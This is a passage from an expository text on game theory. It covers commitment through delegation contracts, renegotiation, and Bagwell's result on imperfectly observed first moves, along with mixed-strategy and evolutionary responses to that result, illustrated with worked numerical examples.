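Compensation of 4 can work better, although it looks like a weaker commitment. A high-cost incumbent now cuts output and pays the 4, while a low-cost incumbent fights. The low-cost incumbent would pay the workers for permission to cut, but less than 1. If the workers agreed to that and the incumbent's costs were high, they would lose more than 3. They can't find out its costs by asking, because a high-cost incumbent would claim to have low ones. If they therefore refuse, the low-cost incumbent fights, and the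 entrant stays out as long as it thinks the chance of low costs is above two thirds.

A contract is *renegotiation-proof* if the principal and delegate, or a firm and its workers, never both agree to replace it, whatever has happened in the game. In this example, the contract has to let the incumbent give way when it gains most from doing so. *Commitment without Reputation* (Gerratana and Koçkesen, 2013) applies the same reasoning to monetary policy. A government gains most from higher inflation when unemployment is high, so a contract that allows some inflation at those times can be more credible than one that always forbids it.

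The contract's safety depends on what the workers believe about the incumbent's costs when it asks for a change. If the chance of low costs is 70%, they expect 1.20 from the old contract (30% of 4), which is more than a low-cost incumbent would pay to change it, so they refuse. If the chance is 90%, they expect only 0.40, so an offer of 0.90 looks attractive. They would refuse it only if they took the request itself as a sign of high costs. Gerratana and Koçkesen's definition allows that inference, because it requires only that some belief about the incumbent's costs would justify a refusal.

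In Dewatripont's model, the union makes the new offer, so the firm makes no request that could arouse the union's suspicion. If the workers made the offer in this example, the contract would survive at 70% but not at 90%, where they would do better to lower the compensation to just under 1. The contract would again be useless if the firm and workers could meet after entry but before the firm learned its costs, because they would then know the same things.

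It still matters whether the other player can read the contract. Gerratana and Koçkesen (2015), in *Commitment without reputation*, find that with public contracts the player who moves second gets the best result she can get from any renegotiation-proof plan. In the entry game, a public contract therefore keeps the entrant out for certain if the chance of low costs is above two thirds. If the contract is secret, there is also an equilibrium in which the entrant enters and the incumbent accommodates it.

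### A principal who cannot see the offer

Player 2 in the ultimatum game may be unable to see which offer her delegate has received. Gerratana and Koçkesen showed in their earlier paper that this limits the threats she can write into the delegate's contract. Her inability to see the offer can also protect those threats from renegotiation.

Suppose again that the delegate keeps whatever the bargain brings and pays player 2 a charge, this time $4, if he accepts an offer. He keeps $1 from a high offer and refuses a low one. After a low offer, he would like player 2 to reduce the charge to $0.50. He would then accept, and each would gain $0.50.

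But she sees only the request. If the offer was high, agreeing would cut her payoff from $4 to $0.50, and a delegate with a high offer would want the reduction even more, since he would keep $4.50 instead of $1. She should refuse unless she is more than seven-eighths sure that the offer was low, and she expected a high one. Player 1 therefore can't rely on renegotiation, and he makes the high offer. Gerratana and Koçkesen show that this outcome also holds under a stricter test that rules out implausible beliefs about who would ask for a new contract.

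The same reasoning applies if player 2 keeps the decision and signs a contract with an outsider, as Schelling's buyer did. Suppose she pays the outsider a fee if she accepts an offer, and $1 less if she refuses. After a low offer she does equally well either way, so she is willing to refuse. Gerratana and Koçkesen point out that no milder contract would earn her more after either offer. This answers the objection that a weak contract is never worse for player 2 than Koçkesen and Ok's tough one, and is sometimes better.

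The commitment depends on player 2 not knowing the offer. If she could verify it later, the delegate could propose a charge of $0.50 if the offer turned out to be low and $4 if high. She would agree, and the threat would fail. Gerratana and Koçkesen therefore assume that the offer can never be verified. They also give player 1 no way to contact player 2. In practice, a proposer who had made a low offer would have good reason to send her a copy.

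Hiding the opponent's move does not always help either. In the coordination game, player 1 gets 3 and player 2 gets 1 if both pick the first option, and these payoffs are swapped if both pick the second. Suppose player 1 picks first, and player 2 wants her delegate to pick the second option whatever player 1 does. Her contract lets the delegate keep her payoff from the game, but he owes her 2 if he picks the second option and 4 if he picks the first.

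If player 1 picks the first option, the delegate would lose 2 under the original contract. He can offer player 2 a new contract that pays her 2.50 whichever option he picks, then match player 1's choice and lose only 1.50. Player 2 gains 0.50 whatever player 1 did, so she agrees without knowing player 1's choice. Player 1 foresees this and picks the first option. Gerratana and Koçkesen use a game of this kind to show that a contract like the original one fails. It would have paid player 2 the same amount in every case, so she had nothing to lose by changing it.

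The two-quantity game has the same weakness. If the contract cannot be changed, a follower who hires a delegate to always play C can induce the leader to play C too. If the follower and her delegate can renegotiate and the leader plays S, their side gains 1.60 by switching to S, and the follower can safely agree to the switch even if she cannot see the leader's action. Because renegotiation weakens the follower's commitment in this way, the leader plays S and regains his commitment value of 1.60.

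The follower can do better when there are more quantities to choose from. Suppose that firm 1 moves first in the market example, firm 2's delegate sees firm 1's output, and firm 2's owner sees only her own firm's output. Gerratana and Koçkesen's results imply that firm 1 can produce any output of at least 4, the Cournot output, in equilibrium, provided that firm 2 makes its best reply and firm 1 does not lose money. Of these equilibria, firm 2 does best in the one where both firms make 4 units. It then earns 16, compared with 9 in the Stackelberg outcome.

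Firm 2 cannot push firm 1 below 4 units. When firm 1 makes more, each extra unit firm 2 makes earns it less profit, so a contract based only on firm 2's output cannot make firm 2's delegate respond by making more too. If firm 1 made fewer than 4 units, it would therefore always gain by raising its output towards 4.

The contract that keeps firm 1's output at 4 units must let the delegate produce nothing in an extreme case. If firm 1 makes more than 4 units, the delegate still makes 4, unless firm 1 makes 12 and leaves firm 2 no profitable sales. He then makes nothing and owes the owner 16 more than usual. Suppose firm 1 makes 6 units and the delegate asks to cut his output to 3. He would pay the owner at most 1 for this change. She refuses if she suspects that firm 1 has made 12, because she would be giving up the 16.

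That suspicion is far-fetched, since firm 1 would earn nothing by making 12 units. The result therefore seems less convincing than the result for the ultimatum game, where player 2 only has to suspect that the offer was the one she expected.

### Public contracts with secret revisions

In *Competing Vertical Structures*, Caillaud, Jullien and Picard (1995) study two principals whose agents play against each other, moving simultaneously. The principals announce contracts publicly but can always renegotiate them in secret. Each agent has private information about himself. According to Gerratana and Koçkesen, he learns it after the renegotiation and may then quit.

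With no private information, secret changes before play would remove the effect of the public contract, just as they removed the bonus of 3. Private information can preserve some of that effect, as a version of the market example shows. Suppose firm 1's manager has an extra cost of either 0 or 1 per unit, with equal chances, and only he finds out which. A manager with no extra cost can pretend to have one, and to prevent this, the owner must overpay him by 1 for every unit she would ask a high-cost manager to make. She can save money by asking a high-cost manager for fewer units, and does best to set his output as if his extra cost were 2 instead of 1. On average, firm 1 then makes 3.33 units, and firm 2, which has no such problem, makes 4.33.

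Now suppose the owner first publishes a contract that promises the manager a generous income on average. She can still replace it in secret, but he will agree only if the new contract is worth at least as much to him. Since she has to pay him that much anyway, she no longer saves anything by asking a high-cost manager to produce less. She treats his extra cost as 1, so firm 1 produces 3.67 units on average and firm 2 produces 4.17. Firm 2 cannot see the final contract, but it knows the manager could have insisted on keeping the published one.

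A small promise of this kind benefits the owner. She was already balancing the manager's pay against lost output, so paying him slightly more costs her very little, and she clearly gains when firm 2 cuts its output. If the firms competed in prices, the same promise would make firm 1 charge less, and firm 2 would hurt firm 1 by charging less too. On this reasoning, the commitment survives when firms compete in quantities but not in prices.

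Caillaud and colleagues state more generally that the effect depends on how each agent's best action changes with the other's, and on whether the opponent's action directly helps or harms the principal. They also find that renegotiation is crucial to the effect in their model. That fits the example, where the public contract matters because the manager can fall back on it when the owner proposes a new one.

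The result depends on the manager signing before he knows his costs and being free to quit afterwards. If he could not quit, the owner could sell him the right to the firm's profits for a fixed sum before he learned his costs. The manager would then choose the most profitable output whatever his costs were, and a published promise would change only the sum he paid.

### Renegotiation that takes time

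Delay in renegotiating can protect a commitment even when nobody has private information. Suppose an asset is worth 12 to a buyer and nothing to the seller, and that the two would agree on a price of 6 if they bargained directly. The seller instead sends an agent who needs her permission to accept less than a minimum price. Getting permission takes a month, and the delay shrinks the total gain from the sale by 5%, to 11.40. If the buyer waits for the seller to permit a lower price, he can expect half of that gain, or 5.70, so he is willing to pay up to 6.30 today.

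With a minimum price of 6.30, the seller earns an extra 0.30. A minimum of 10 would fail because the buyer would rather wait a month than pay it, so the seller can gain no more from the commitment than the buyer would lose by waiting.

Bester and Sákovics (2001), in *Delegated bargaining and renegotiation*, study a seller who can bargain with a buyer directly or through an intermediary. The intermediary can interrupt the talks to renegotiate his own contract. They find that the delay this causes preserves part of the commitment, and that delegation always brings some gain if the players are patient enough.

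The condition about patience is surprising, because patient players lose little from a delay. One possible explanation is that when two sides take turns making offers, the price depends on how much one side loses by waiting relative to the other, and that ratio can favour the seller even when both losses are small. The delay is still essential, because if the intermediary could get new terms in a one-minute phone call, the buyer would have almost no reason to pay more.

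*Delegated Bargaining and Renegotiation* also extends its model to markets where people search for trading partners, and finds that the gains from delegation are smaller when search is more efficient. A buyer who can quickly find another seller does not have to wait while the first seller and her agent renegotiate.

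## Theory: why a small error in observation can remove the leader's advantage

Suppose the leader's choice is final, and the follower receives a report of it that is nearly always right before she chooses. Even this small chance of error can remove the leader's advantage, although one would expect him to keep nearly all of it.

Models of commitment usually assume that one player moves first and that the next player sees the move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, kept the first assumption but relaxed the second, and argued that the leader then keeps none of the advantage of moving first.

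### The theorem and its proof

The leader chooses an action, and the follower receives a signal about it before choosing her reply. The theorem requires that every signal have some chance, however small, of following every action, so that no signal proves what the leader did. It also requires that the follower have only one best reply to each of the leader's actions. Huck and Müller explain that under these conditions, if neither player randomises, the Nash equilibrium outcomes are exactly those of the game in which both choose at the same time.

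To prove this, take any equilibrium in which neither player randomises, and call the leader's action a*. The follower's plan is a best reply to a*, so in effect she knows what the leader will do before any signal arrives. If she then receives a signal that usually follows some other action, she treats it as an error, because by the first condition that signal can also follow a*. She still wants to play a best reply to a*. By the second condition there is only one, b*, so she plays b* after every signal.

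Let f(s|a*) be the probability of signal s when the leader plays a*, and let v be the follower's payoff. If she answers each signal s with β(s), her expected payoff is the sum, over all signals, of f(s|a*) × v(a*, β(s)). Every f(s|a*) is positive, so she maximizes the sum only by choosing b* after every signal.

The follower will play b* whatever the leader does, so the leader's choice of a* must be a best reply to b*. Thus a* and b* are best replies to each other, which makes them a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. Conversely, any such equilibrium is also an equilibrium when the follower observes the leader's action imperfectly, because she loses nothing by ignoring her signals, and if she ignores them the leader has no reason to change his action.

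The second condition matters because a follower with two equally good replies could use the signal to choose between them. Suppose that in the two-quantity game she earned 2.40 from either reply to S. She could then match her reply to the signal without lowering her payoff, and the leader would prefer S as long as the signal was wrong less than a quarter of the time. This exception is narrow, since any small change in her payoffs would break the tie.

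Only part of the theorem extends to games with several leaders and followers. Huck and Müller report that if the leaders don't randomise in an equilibrium of the simultaneous game, its outcome is still an equilibrium outcome when the followers see noisy signals, but that the noisy game can have other equilibrium outcomes too. One possible reason is that the followers may have more than one way to coordinate, even when they are all sure what the leaders did. They could then use a signal they all see to choose between those ways.

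### A 1% error in the two-quantity game

Suppose the signal in the two-quantity game shows the wrong action 1% of the time. The follower has four plans that involve no randomising.

| Follower's plan | Leader's payoff from S | Leader's payoff from C | Leader's best reply | Follower's best plan against that reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always play S | 4.80 | 6.40 | C | Always play C |
| Always play C | 1.60 | 3.20 | C | Always play C |
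| Match the signal | 4.77 | 3.23 | S | Always play S |
| Do the opposite of the signal | 1.63 | 6.37 | C | Always play C |

"Always play C" is the only plan that is the follower's best response to the leader's reply to that plan. Both players therefore choose C, and the leader earns 3.20 and loses his entire commitment value of 1.60.

The Stackelberg outcome would require the follower to match the signal. But if the leader is certain to play S, every signal of C is false, and matching a false signal lowers the follower's payoff by 1.60. This happens once in 100 games, so she loses 0.016 per game on average by matching, and she would rather always play S. The leader would then switch to C and earn 6.40.

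Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows how sure she must be that the leader played S before she disregards a signal of C. A wrong reply lowers her payoff by 1.60 whichever action the leader has played, so she matches the action she thinks more likely. If she puts the chance of S at 90% before she looks, a signal of C lowers it to about 8%, and she plays C. If she starts at 99%, the signal leaves her at exactly 50%. If she starts at 99.9%, she is still 91% sure of S after seeing C, and she plays S. In an equilibrium without randomising, she starts at 100%, so no fallible signal can change her belief.

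Bagwell's example has the same structure as the two-quantity game. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives its payoffs. The leader gets 5 if both play S, 4 if both play C, 3 if he plays S and the follower plays C, and 6 if he plays C and she plays S. Subtracting 2 from each number and multiplying by 1.6 gives the leader's payoffs in the two-quantity game. A wrong reply always lowers the follower's payoff by 1, compared with 1.60 in the two-quantity game. Turocy computed every equilibrium of Bagwell's example for a signal that is right 99% of the time. There are three, and in the only one without randomising, both play C.

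### Why a better signal does not help

If the error rate is ε, matching the signal lowers the follower's expected payoff by 1.60ε per game when she is sure the leader plays S. With one error in a million, the loss is only 0.0000016, but she still does better by ignoring the signal, so the leader still plays C. Without randomising, he can earn 4.80 when the error rate is exactly zero and only 3.20 at any rate above zero. A second, independent report would not help him, because both reports could be wrong.

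The jump occurs because a follower who is sure of S never sees a false signal when the error rate is zero, so planning to answer C with C does not lower her payoff. Koçkesen and Ok's tough contract relied on the same kind of tie, but a slight chance of being observed broke that tie in favour of the commitment, whereas here a slight chance of error breaks it against the commitment.

The theorem depends on the strong assumption that the follower will act to avoid a loss of just 0.0000016. If she accepts a payoff within 0.02 of her best, she can match the signal at a 1% error rate, and the leader can then rely on S.

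A more serious limitation is that Bagwell excludes randomising. Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that his claim depends on this, because his game always has a mixed equilibrium close to the Stackelberg outcome when the noise is small. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996), in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games*, find something similar for many players. With a little noise, the game may have no equilibrium close to a particular subgame perfect outcome, but unless the payoffs are special, it has equilibria close to at least one such outcome.

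The leader loses his advantage as much because the follower is certain of his move as because her signal is noisy. Suppose the leader slips and plays C 2% of the time when he means to play S, while the signal is still wrong 1% of the time. If the follower sees C, a slip is now about twice as likely as a false signal, so she plays C. The leader therefore does best to aim for S, and he earns about 4.74 on average.

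In the two-quantity game, this works whenever slips are more common than false signals. Huck and Müller mention a model by Adolph (1996) that also combines slips with noise. According to their one-sentence summary, play approaches the simultaneous outcome when noise is small relative to slips, which is the opposite of the result calculated here.

### Reports that sometimes fail to arrive

A missing report can do much less harm than a false one. Suppose that the follower sees the leader's true action with probability p and otherwise sees nothing. If she sees it, she plays S after S and C after C. If she sees nothing, she plays S with some probability z. The leader's expected payoffs are:

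- from S: 4.80p + (1 − p) × [4.80z + 1.60(1 − z)]
- from C: 3.20p + (1 − p) × [6.40z + 3.20(1 − z)]

The first minus the second is 1.60p − 1.60(1 − p), or 1.60 × (2p − 1). The guess z drops out because C earns the leader 1.60 more than S against a follower who has seen nothing, whichever action she picks. S is therefore his only equilibrium choice when p is above one half. A follower who sees nothing can work this out, so she plays S too, and he earns the full 4.80. If p is below one half, he plays C and earns 3.20. This threshold is calculated from the payoffs of the two-quantity game and would change with different payoffs; it is not a published theorem.

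So a leader would prefer a channel that loses 40% of its reports to one that gets 1% of them wrong, at least if neither player randomises. Bagwell's first condition fails when reports can only go missing, because a report of C can never follow S. Even if the follower was sure the leader had chosen S, she can't dismiss a report of C as an error.

In the market example, firm 1's gain shrank gradually as its contract became less likely to leak. When the leader has only two quantities to choose from, it keeps either all of its advantage or none.

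Taken literally, the theorem makes this protection fragile. If a channel loses 40% of reports and gets one in a million wrong, any report can again follow any action, and the only equilibrium without randomising is for both to play C. Hardly any real channel is free of error, so the theorem would make almost every commitment by a first mover worthless, even those that the follower can check almost perfectly. That seems a good reason to doubt that equilibria without randomising are the right guide when errors are very small.

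### Reports that are true but vague

A report can also be accurate without being exact. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier (2022), in *The Limits of Limited Commitment*, study a leader who can commit only to a range of actions. He publicly picks one of several sets of actions, and then both players act at the same time, with the leader restricted to his set. An earlier version, *The Limits of Commitment* (2022), gives the example of a fishing company. Competitors can count the boats it sends out but don't know how much it has decided to catch, so it has committed only to a maximum catch.

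The same analysis covers a leader who has already acted and a follower who learns only which set contains his action. Bizzotto and colleagues prove that the outcomes are the same if the sets don't overlap and the follower assumes that the leader chose the action in the reported set that is best for him, given how she will respond to the report.

The market example shows that a leader can keep its full advantage even when the follower learns little about its output. Firm 1 chooses its output first, and firm 2 learns only whether it is at least 6 units. If it is, firm 2 expects exactly 6 and makes 3. Firm 1 would then prefer to make 4.5, but it can't go below 6 without changing what firm 2 learns, so 6 is its best choice in that range, as firm 2 expects. If firm 1's output is below 6, firm 2 expects the Cournot output of 4 and makes 4 itself. Firm 1 earns 18 in the first case and 16 in the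 second, so it makes 6 units and gets the full Stackelberg profit.

Other cutoffs also help firm 1, within limits.

| Firm 2 learns whether firm 1's output is at least | Firm 1's output | Firm 2's output | Firm 1's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 3.5 | 17.5 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | 18 |
| 7 | 7 | 2.5 | 17.5 |
| 9 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

With a cutoff of 9, firm 1 would earn only 13.5 by reaching it, so it produces its Cournot output instead. Customers do best with a cutoff just below 8, which leads the two firms to make almost 10 units in total, compared with 9 if firm 2 sees firm 1's exact output and 8 if it sees nothing. Bizzotto and colleagues also find, in the duopoly they study, that a report with only two possible values can be better for customers and for total welfare than either full observation or none.

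An upper limit would not help firm 1. If firm 2 knew only that firm 1 could make at most 6 units, it would expect 4, because firm 1 would have no reason to make more. The fishing company's boats have the same drawback if the company wants its competitors to expect a large catch.

Bizzotto and colleagues prove that when the sets are unbroken ranges that don't overlap, the leader earns at least his lowest Cournot payoff and at most his Stackelberg payoff. If a report can combine separate ranges, he may earn less than he would if the follower saw nothing.

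In their example, the leader's Cournot output is 5/11, or about 0.45. The follower learns only whether his output is in a middle range, above 1/8 and up to 1/3. In one equilibrium, when she learns that it is outside this range, she assumes it is 1/8 and produces a large output. Her belief is reasonable because 1/8 is the leader's best choice outside the range against that response. To avoid this, the leader produces 1/3 and earns about 0.08, compared with 0.12 in the Cournot outcome. The Cournot outcome is also an equilibrium under this reporting rule, but the players may not reach it.

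Such reports can hurt the leader if the two sides react strongly to each other. Bizzotto and colleagues show that, under some regularity conditions, this can happen if the product of the slopes of the two best replies at the Cournot outcome is above one half. In their example, each firm's unit cost falls as it produces more, and the product is about 0.69. In the market example, each firm cuts its output by half a unit when the other adds one, so the product is one quarter. Their full result implies that, in this market, no true report can push firm 1's profit below 16, however it divides up the outputs.

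Forward induction, which Koçkesen and Ok used to rule out the equilibria without hiring, eliminates some but not all of these bad outcomes for the leader. If the players always settle on the equilibrium he likes best among those consistent with a report, he earns at least his highest Cournot payoff.

### Preferences that others can sometimes see

Vickers's example of managers who like to fight suggests that preferences can commit people in much the same way as contracts. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) studies which preferences survive when people act on what they want but their material payoffs determine whose preferences spread. Randomly paired people play a two-person game, and the probability that they see each other's preferences can be zero, one or anything in between.

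Dekel and colleagues find that a stable outcome must be efficient if people always see each other's preferences. If they never do, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium, and every *strict* equilibrium, in which each player would do worse by changing strategy alone, is stable. The second result resembles Katz's benchmark for secret contracts, because nobody can respond to a preference they can't see.

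In the intermediate case, stability depends on the kind of signal people receive. Dekel and colleagues found that a strict equilibrium can become unstable if people receive, even very rarely, a signal that fully reveals the other person's preferences. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, calls this finding surprising and shows that when the signal is almost uninformative, all strict equilibria are stable, however often people receive it.

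A simplified example shows why a rare but reliable signal can have such a large effect. Two people earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. At first everyone chooses B, which is a strict but inefficient equilibrium. Then a few newcomers arrive who don't mind which option they choose. They choose A when they recognise each other, and B otherwise. When two newcomers meet, there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that both recognise each other, and otherwise neither does. Newcomers therefore earn 2 when they recognise each other and 1 in every other meeting. On average they earn slightly more than the rest of the population, so their preferences spread.

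Now suppose that newcomers always get a signal about the other person, but it is wrong 1% of the time, and that one person in a thousand is a newcomer. Someone the signal identifies as a newcomer is then about ten times as likely to be an ordinary player, who will choose B, as to be a newcomer. Newcomers who trust the signal therefore do worse than everyone else. They would do better to ignore it, for the same reason that Bagwell's follower ignores his signal, but then they have no advantage that could make their preferences spread.

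## Theory: how mixed strategies and private information restore part of the advantage

Bagwell's theorem covers only equilibria in which neither player randomises. He worked out the mixed equilibria of his example but based his conclusion on the equilibrium without randomising. In *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, van Damme and Hurkens object that game theorists have given no good reason for excluding mixed equilibria. In the two-quantity game, one mixed equilibrium preserves nearly all of the leader's advantage when errors are rare.

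### A leader who plays C now and then

The leader loses his advantage when the follower is so sure of S that she dismisses every report of C. He can prevent this by occasionally playing C.

Suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the leader plays S in 99 games out of 100. In 10,000 games, he plays S 9,900 times and C 100 times. The follower receives 198 reports of C, of which 99 are true and 99 are false. Since a report of C is as likely to be true as false, she does equally well with either reply, so she is willing to answer some of these reports with C.

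Let x be the probability that the leader plays S, and ε the error rate of the reports. A false report of C has probability xε, and a true one has probability (1 − x)(1 − ε). A wrong reply lowers the follower's payoff by 1.60 in both cases, so after a report of C she is indifferent when the two probabilities are equal, which happens at x = 1 − ε. She would ignore reports of C if he played S more often, and always believe them if he played it less often. After a report of S, she is nearly certain that he played S, so she plays S too.

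The leader will randomise only if S and C earn him the same. He earns 1.60 more from C than from S whatever the follower plays, and 3.20 more when she plays S than when she plays C. He is therefore indifferent if playing S raises the probability that she plays S by 0.5.

Suppose she answers a report of C with S with probability r. The chance that she plays S is then (1 − ε) + εr if he plays S, and ε + (1 − ε)r if he plays C. The difference is (1 − 2ε)(1 − r), and it equals one half when

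r = (1 − 4ε)/(2 − 4ε).

Huck and Müller give the same formulas for this game. Van Damme and Hurkens call this equilibrium the *noisy Stackelberg equilibrium* because it approaches the Stackelberg outcome as the errors vanish. The leader's expected payoff is 4.80 − 1.60ε/(1 − 2ε).

| Error rate | Chance that the leader plays S | Chance that the follower plays S after a report of C | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
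|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 49% | 4.78 | 2.41 |
| 10% | 90% | 37.5% | 4.60 | 2.48 |
| 20% | 80% | 17% | 4.27 | 2.56 |
| Just under 25% | 75% | Almost 0 | 4.00 | 2.60 |
| Above 25% | 0 | 0 | 3.20 | 4.80 |

At a 1% error rate, the leader keeps 1.58 of his commitment value of 1.60. His payoff falls gradually as the signal gets worse, then drops from 4.00 to 3.20 at an error rate of 25%. Beyond that point, even a follower who believed every report would be less than 50 percentage points more likely to play S when the leader plays S than when he plays C. The leader then does better with C whatever the follower plans, so the only equilibrium is the one in the last row of the table.

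The leader earns 4.78 on average whether he plays C or S. C earns as much as S because the follower ignores about half of the accurate reports of C, and he collects 6.40 when she does. Against this follower, he would earn just as much by playing S 90% or 100% of the time. He plays it 99% of the time because she would change her own behaviour if she expected any other proportion. Every mixed equilibrium has this feature, which makes people doubt that players would settle on exactly the right proportions.

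### Which equilibrium to expect

The other mixed equilibrium is close to the Cournot outcome. The leader plays S with probability ε. The follower plays C after every report of C, and after a report of S plays S with probability 1/(2 − 4ε), or about 51% at a 1% error rate. The leader's payoff rises with the error rate, from 3.22 at 1% to 3.40 at 10% and 4.00 at 25%, where it equals his payoff in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium.

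At a 1% error rate, the leader therefore earns 4.78, 3.22 and 3.20 in the three equilibria. The follower earns 2.41, 4.76 and 4.80, and so ranks them in the opposite order. The two players therefore cannot select an equilibrium by choosing the one they both prefer.

Van Damme and Hurkens combine elements of Harsanyi and Selten's 1988 theory and Harsanyi's 1995 work into a method for choosing one equilibrium. In Bagwell's game, this method selects the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. According to Huck and Müller, Van Damme and Hurkens also give several arguments that perfectly rational players should regard this equilibrium as the only focal one, meaning the one both would expect without discussing it.

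Adolph and Wolfstetter (1996), in *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, call this method unusual because it rejects a strict equilibrium in favour of a weak one. In the Cournot equilibrium, each player would lose by changing plans alone, whereas the leader in the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium could switch to S or C for good at no loss, as long as the follower did not notice.

The objection is fair, but the Cournot equilibrium is strict for the follower by only a small margin. If the leader always plays C and the follower starts treating reports of S as true, the follower loses only 0.016 per game, and less as errors become rarer.

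With a 1% error rate, the follower does best to match the signal if she thinks the chance of S is between 1% and 99%. The leader does best to play S if he thinks the chance that she matches the signal, rather than ignoring it, is above 51%. Players who are moderately unsure of each other would therefore start out close to the Stackelberg outcome. But if the follower becomes more than 99% sure of S, she ignores the signal and the leader is again tempted to play C, so the eventual outcome depends on how the players learn.

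### What happens when players learn

In *An Evolutionary Analysis of Bagwell's Example*, Oechssler and Schlag (1997) study populations of leaders and followers who gradually drop plans that do badly. They compare three kinds of learning in the two-quantity game with rescaled payoffs.

In the first kind, the plans that do best spread and the worst ones decline, at rates that change smoothly. With any noise in the signal, a population that starts close enough to the Cournot outcome moves to it and stays there. The range of starting points from which this happens does not vanish as errors become rarer. When most followers always play C, a leader who plays S earns 1.60 less than one who plays C, so leaders who play S soon disappear. Followers who believe reports of S can profit only while some leaders play S, and by the time these followers become common, hardly any of those leaders are left.

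Near the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium, the mix of strategies in the population cycles. When almost every leader plays S, followers who always play S do slightly better than those who match the signal, so they spread. Leaders then begin to profit from C, which makes matching the signal worthwhile again and drives leaders back to S. In the replicator dynamic, the most common model of this type, a plan's share of the population grows at a rate proportional to how far its payoff exceeds the average, and the cycling never dies out. In a version that biologists use, which divides these growth rates by the average payoff, the population settles at the equilibrium.

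The second kind of learning takes place in groups of limited size, whose members occasionally try a plan at random. If these experiments are very rare and each group has more than 1/ε players, the Cournot outcome prevails almost all the time in the long run. At a 1% error rate, this requires more than 100 players per group. A single leader who tries S is then less than 1% of the leaders, too few to make reports of S believable. At least two players must therefore experiment at once to move the population away from the Cournot outcome, while one is enough to move it away from any other outcome. With one error in a million, each group would need more than a million members, and Oechssler and Schlag get no clear answer for smaller groups.

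The third kind favours the leader. At every moment, a small fraction of players switch to the best reply to the exact current mix of plans on the other side. The population then moves to the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium from most starting points, and the exceptions disappear as the errors become rarer.

Oechssler and Schlag consider this process somewhat unrealistic because players would have to know the exact mix. Suppose that the error rate is 1% and 3% of leaders play S. The follower's best plan is then to match the signal. But if she has learned by watching 20 leaders, there is a more than 50% chance that she saw none of them play S, in which case she will ignore the signal and play C.

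The published version of this analysis, Schlag and Oechssler's *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, concludes that almost all the learning processes it considers allow the Cournot equilibrium as an outcome, and that often it is the only one. That seems a serious problem for van Damme and Hurkens's selection argument in large populations where people copy whatever has worked. It matters less for two firms that study each other's incentives closely. The second result may also describe a very distant future, since it depends on players experimenting, which they almost never do.

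### Slips, and doubts about unlikely signals

Small mistakes by the leader can settle the choice of equilibrium in his favour. In the earlier example, the follower believed reports of C because slips were twice as common as false signals. Suppose the leader also plays S by mistake 2% of the time when he means to play C. A report of S is then about twice as likely to come from a slip as from a false signal, so the follower believes those reports too. The Cournot equilibrium disappears, and in the only remaining equilibrium the leader aims for S.

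This agrees with Oechssler and Schlag's account of Adolph's model, in which mistakes in carrying out plans restore the commitment, so Huck and Müller's contrary summary is probably wrong.

Kim's *Proposing New Equilibrium Concepts in Dynamic Games with Noisy Signals* changes what the follower may believe, not how the leader behaves. Kim finds it unreasonable that a follower who expects S must dismiss every report of C, and gives the example of a reader who expects the word "memento" but sees "momentu". People who mean to write "memento" seldom misspell it that way, so the reader should suspect that the writer meant "momentum".

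Kim therefore requires the follower to apply Bayes' rule only if the signal's probability under the equilibrium action exceeds a certain minimum. Otherwise, she may conclude that the leader did something else. If the minimum in the two-quantity game is 2% and the error rate is 1%, a follower who expects S may believe a report of C. She then matches the signal, and the leader plays S without randomising.

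In support, Kim cites experiments in which people depart from Bayes' rule more often after very unlikely events. But in Kim's equilibrium the leader always plays S, so the follower is wrong every time she acts on her doubts, though this lowers her payoff very little. A greater weakness is that Kim's requirement is looser than the usual one, so it rules out none of the old equilibria. The follower may believe a surprising signal, but she may also ignore it, and both players may still choose C.

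People may read a surprising move as deliberate, a rule that Koçkesen and Ok applied to the hiring of delegates. This rule would give the follower a reason to believe a report of S. A leader who plays S when everyone expects C can gain only if the follower responds to it, so she might take the report as a sign that he is counting on her to respond. With noise, however, she can also dismiss the report as an error, and according to the standard theory she should do so in the Cournot equilibrium.

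Ferreira (2010), in *Bagwell's paradox, forward induction and outside option games*, shows that noise need not destroy advantages that depend on this kind of reasoning from the start. In the coordination game with a sure payoff of 2, Player 1 would enter only to pick the first option. Player 2's choice affects her payoff only if he has entered, so she loses nothing by picking the first option too, even when the report of his entry may be false. Player 1 can therefore enter and collect 3 instead of 2.

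### More players, and a supplier who names the price

Güth and colleagues extended the argument to many leaders and followers, but only for *generic* payoffs, meaning that no player has an exact tie between payoffs that any small change would break. Somebody who sets a price can create such ties by design, though they hardly ever arise by chance.

Bhaskar (2009), in *Commitment and observability in a contracting environment*, studies leaders who, before they can act, must buy an essential input from a supplier who sets the price. Suppose the leader in the two-quantity game needs a special machine to play S, which only one firm makes, at no cost. The follower doesn't see what the leader pays. If the follower observes the leader's action perfectly, the machine is worth 1.60 to him, so the supplier charges 1.60 and takes his entire commitment value.

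Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time. To keep the follower attentive, the leader has to buy the machine in only 99 games out of 100, and he will do this only if he is indifferent between buying and not buying. But then the supplier could cut the price slightly and sell a machine every time. The supplier has this incentive at any price above zero, so no such price can last while the leader randomises.

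The supplier therefore earns nothing if the players reach the noisy Stackelberg equilibrium. In this example, the leader then keeps 4.78 with a slightly unreliable signal, compared with 3.20 with a perfect one.

Bhaskar shows that this holds more generally. The players' actions can be close to those under perfect observation, but the supplier's profit cannot. An earlier version, *Commitment and Observability in an Economic Environment* (Bhaskar 2005), concludes that the whole outcome can be close to the one under perfect observation only if the leader does not need commitment or if those who set the prices have no monopoly power.

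The result may matter for delegation too, because a delegate who sets her own fee and can't be replaced is in much the same position as the supplier. The problem does not arise if many equally good delegates compete for the job, as Fershtman and Judd in effect assume.

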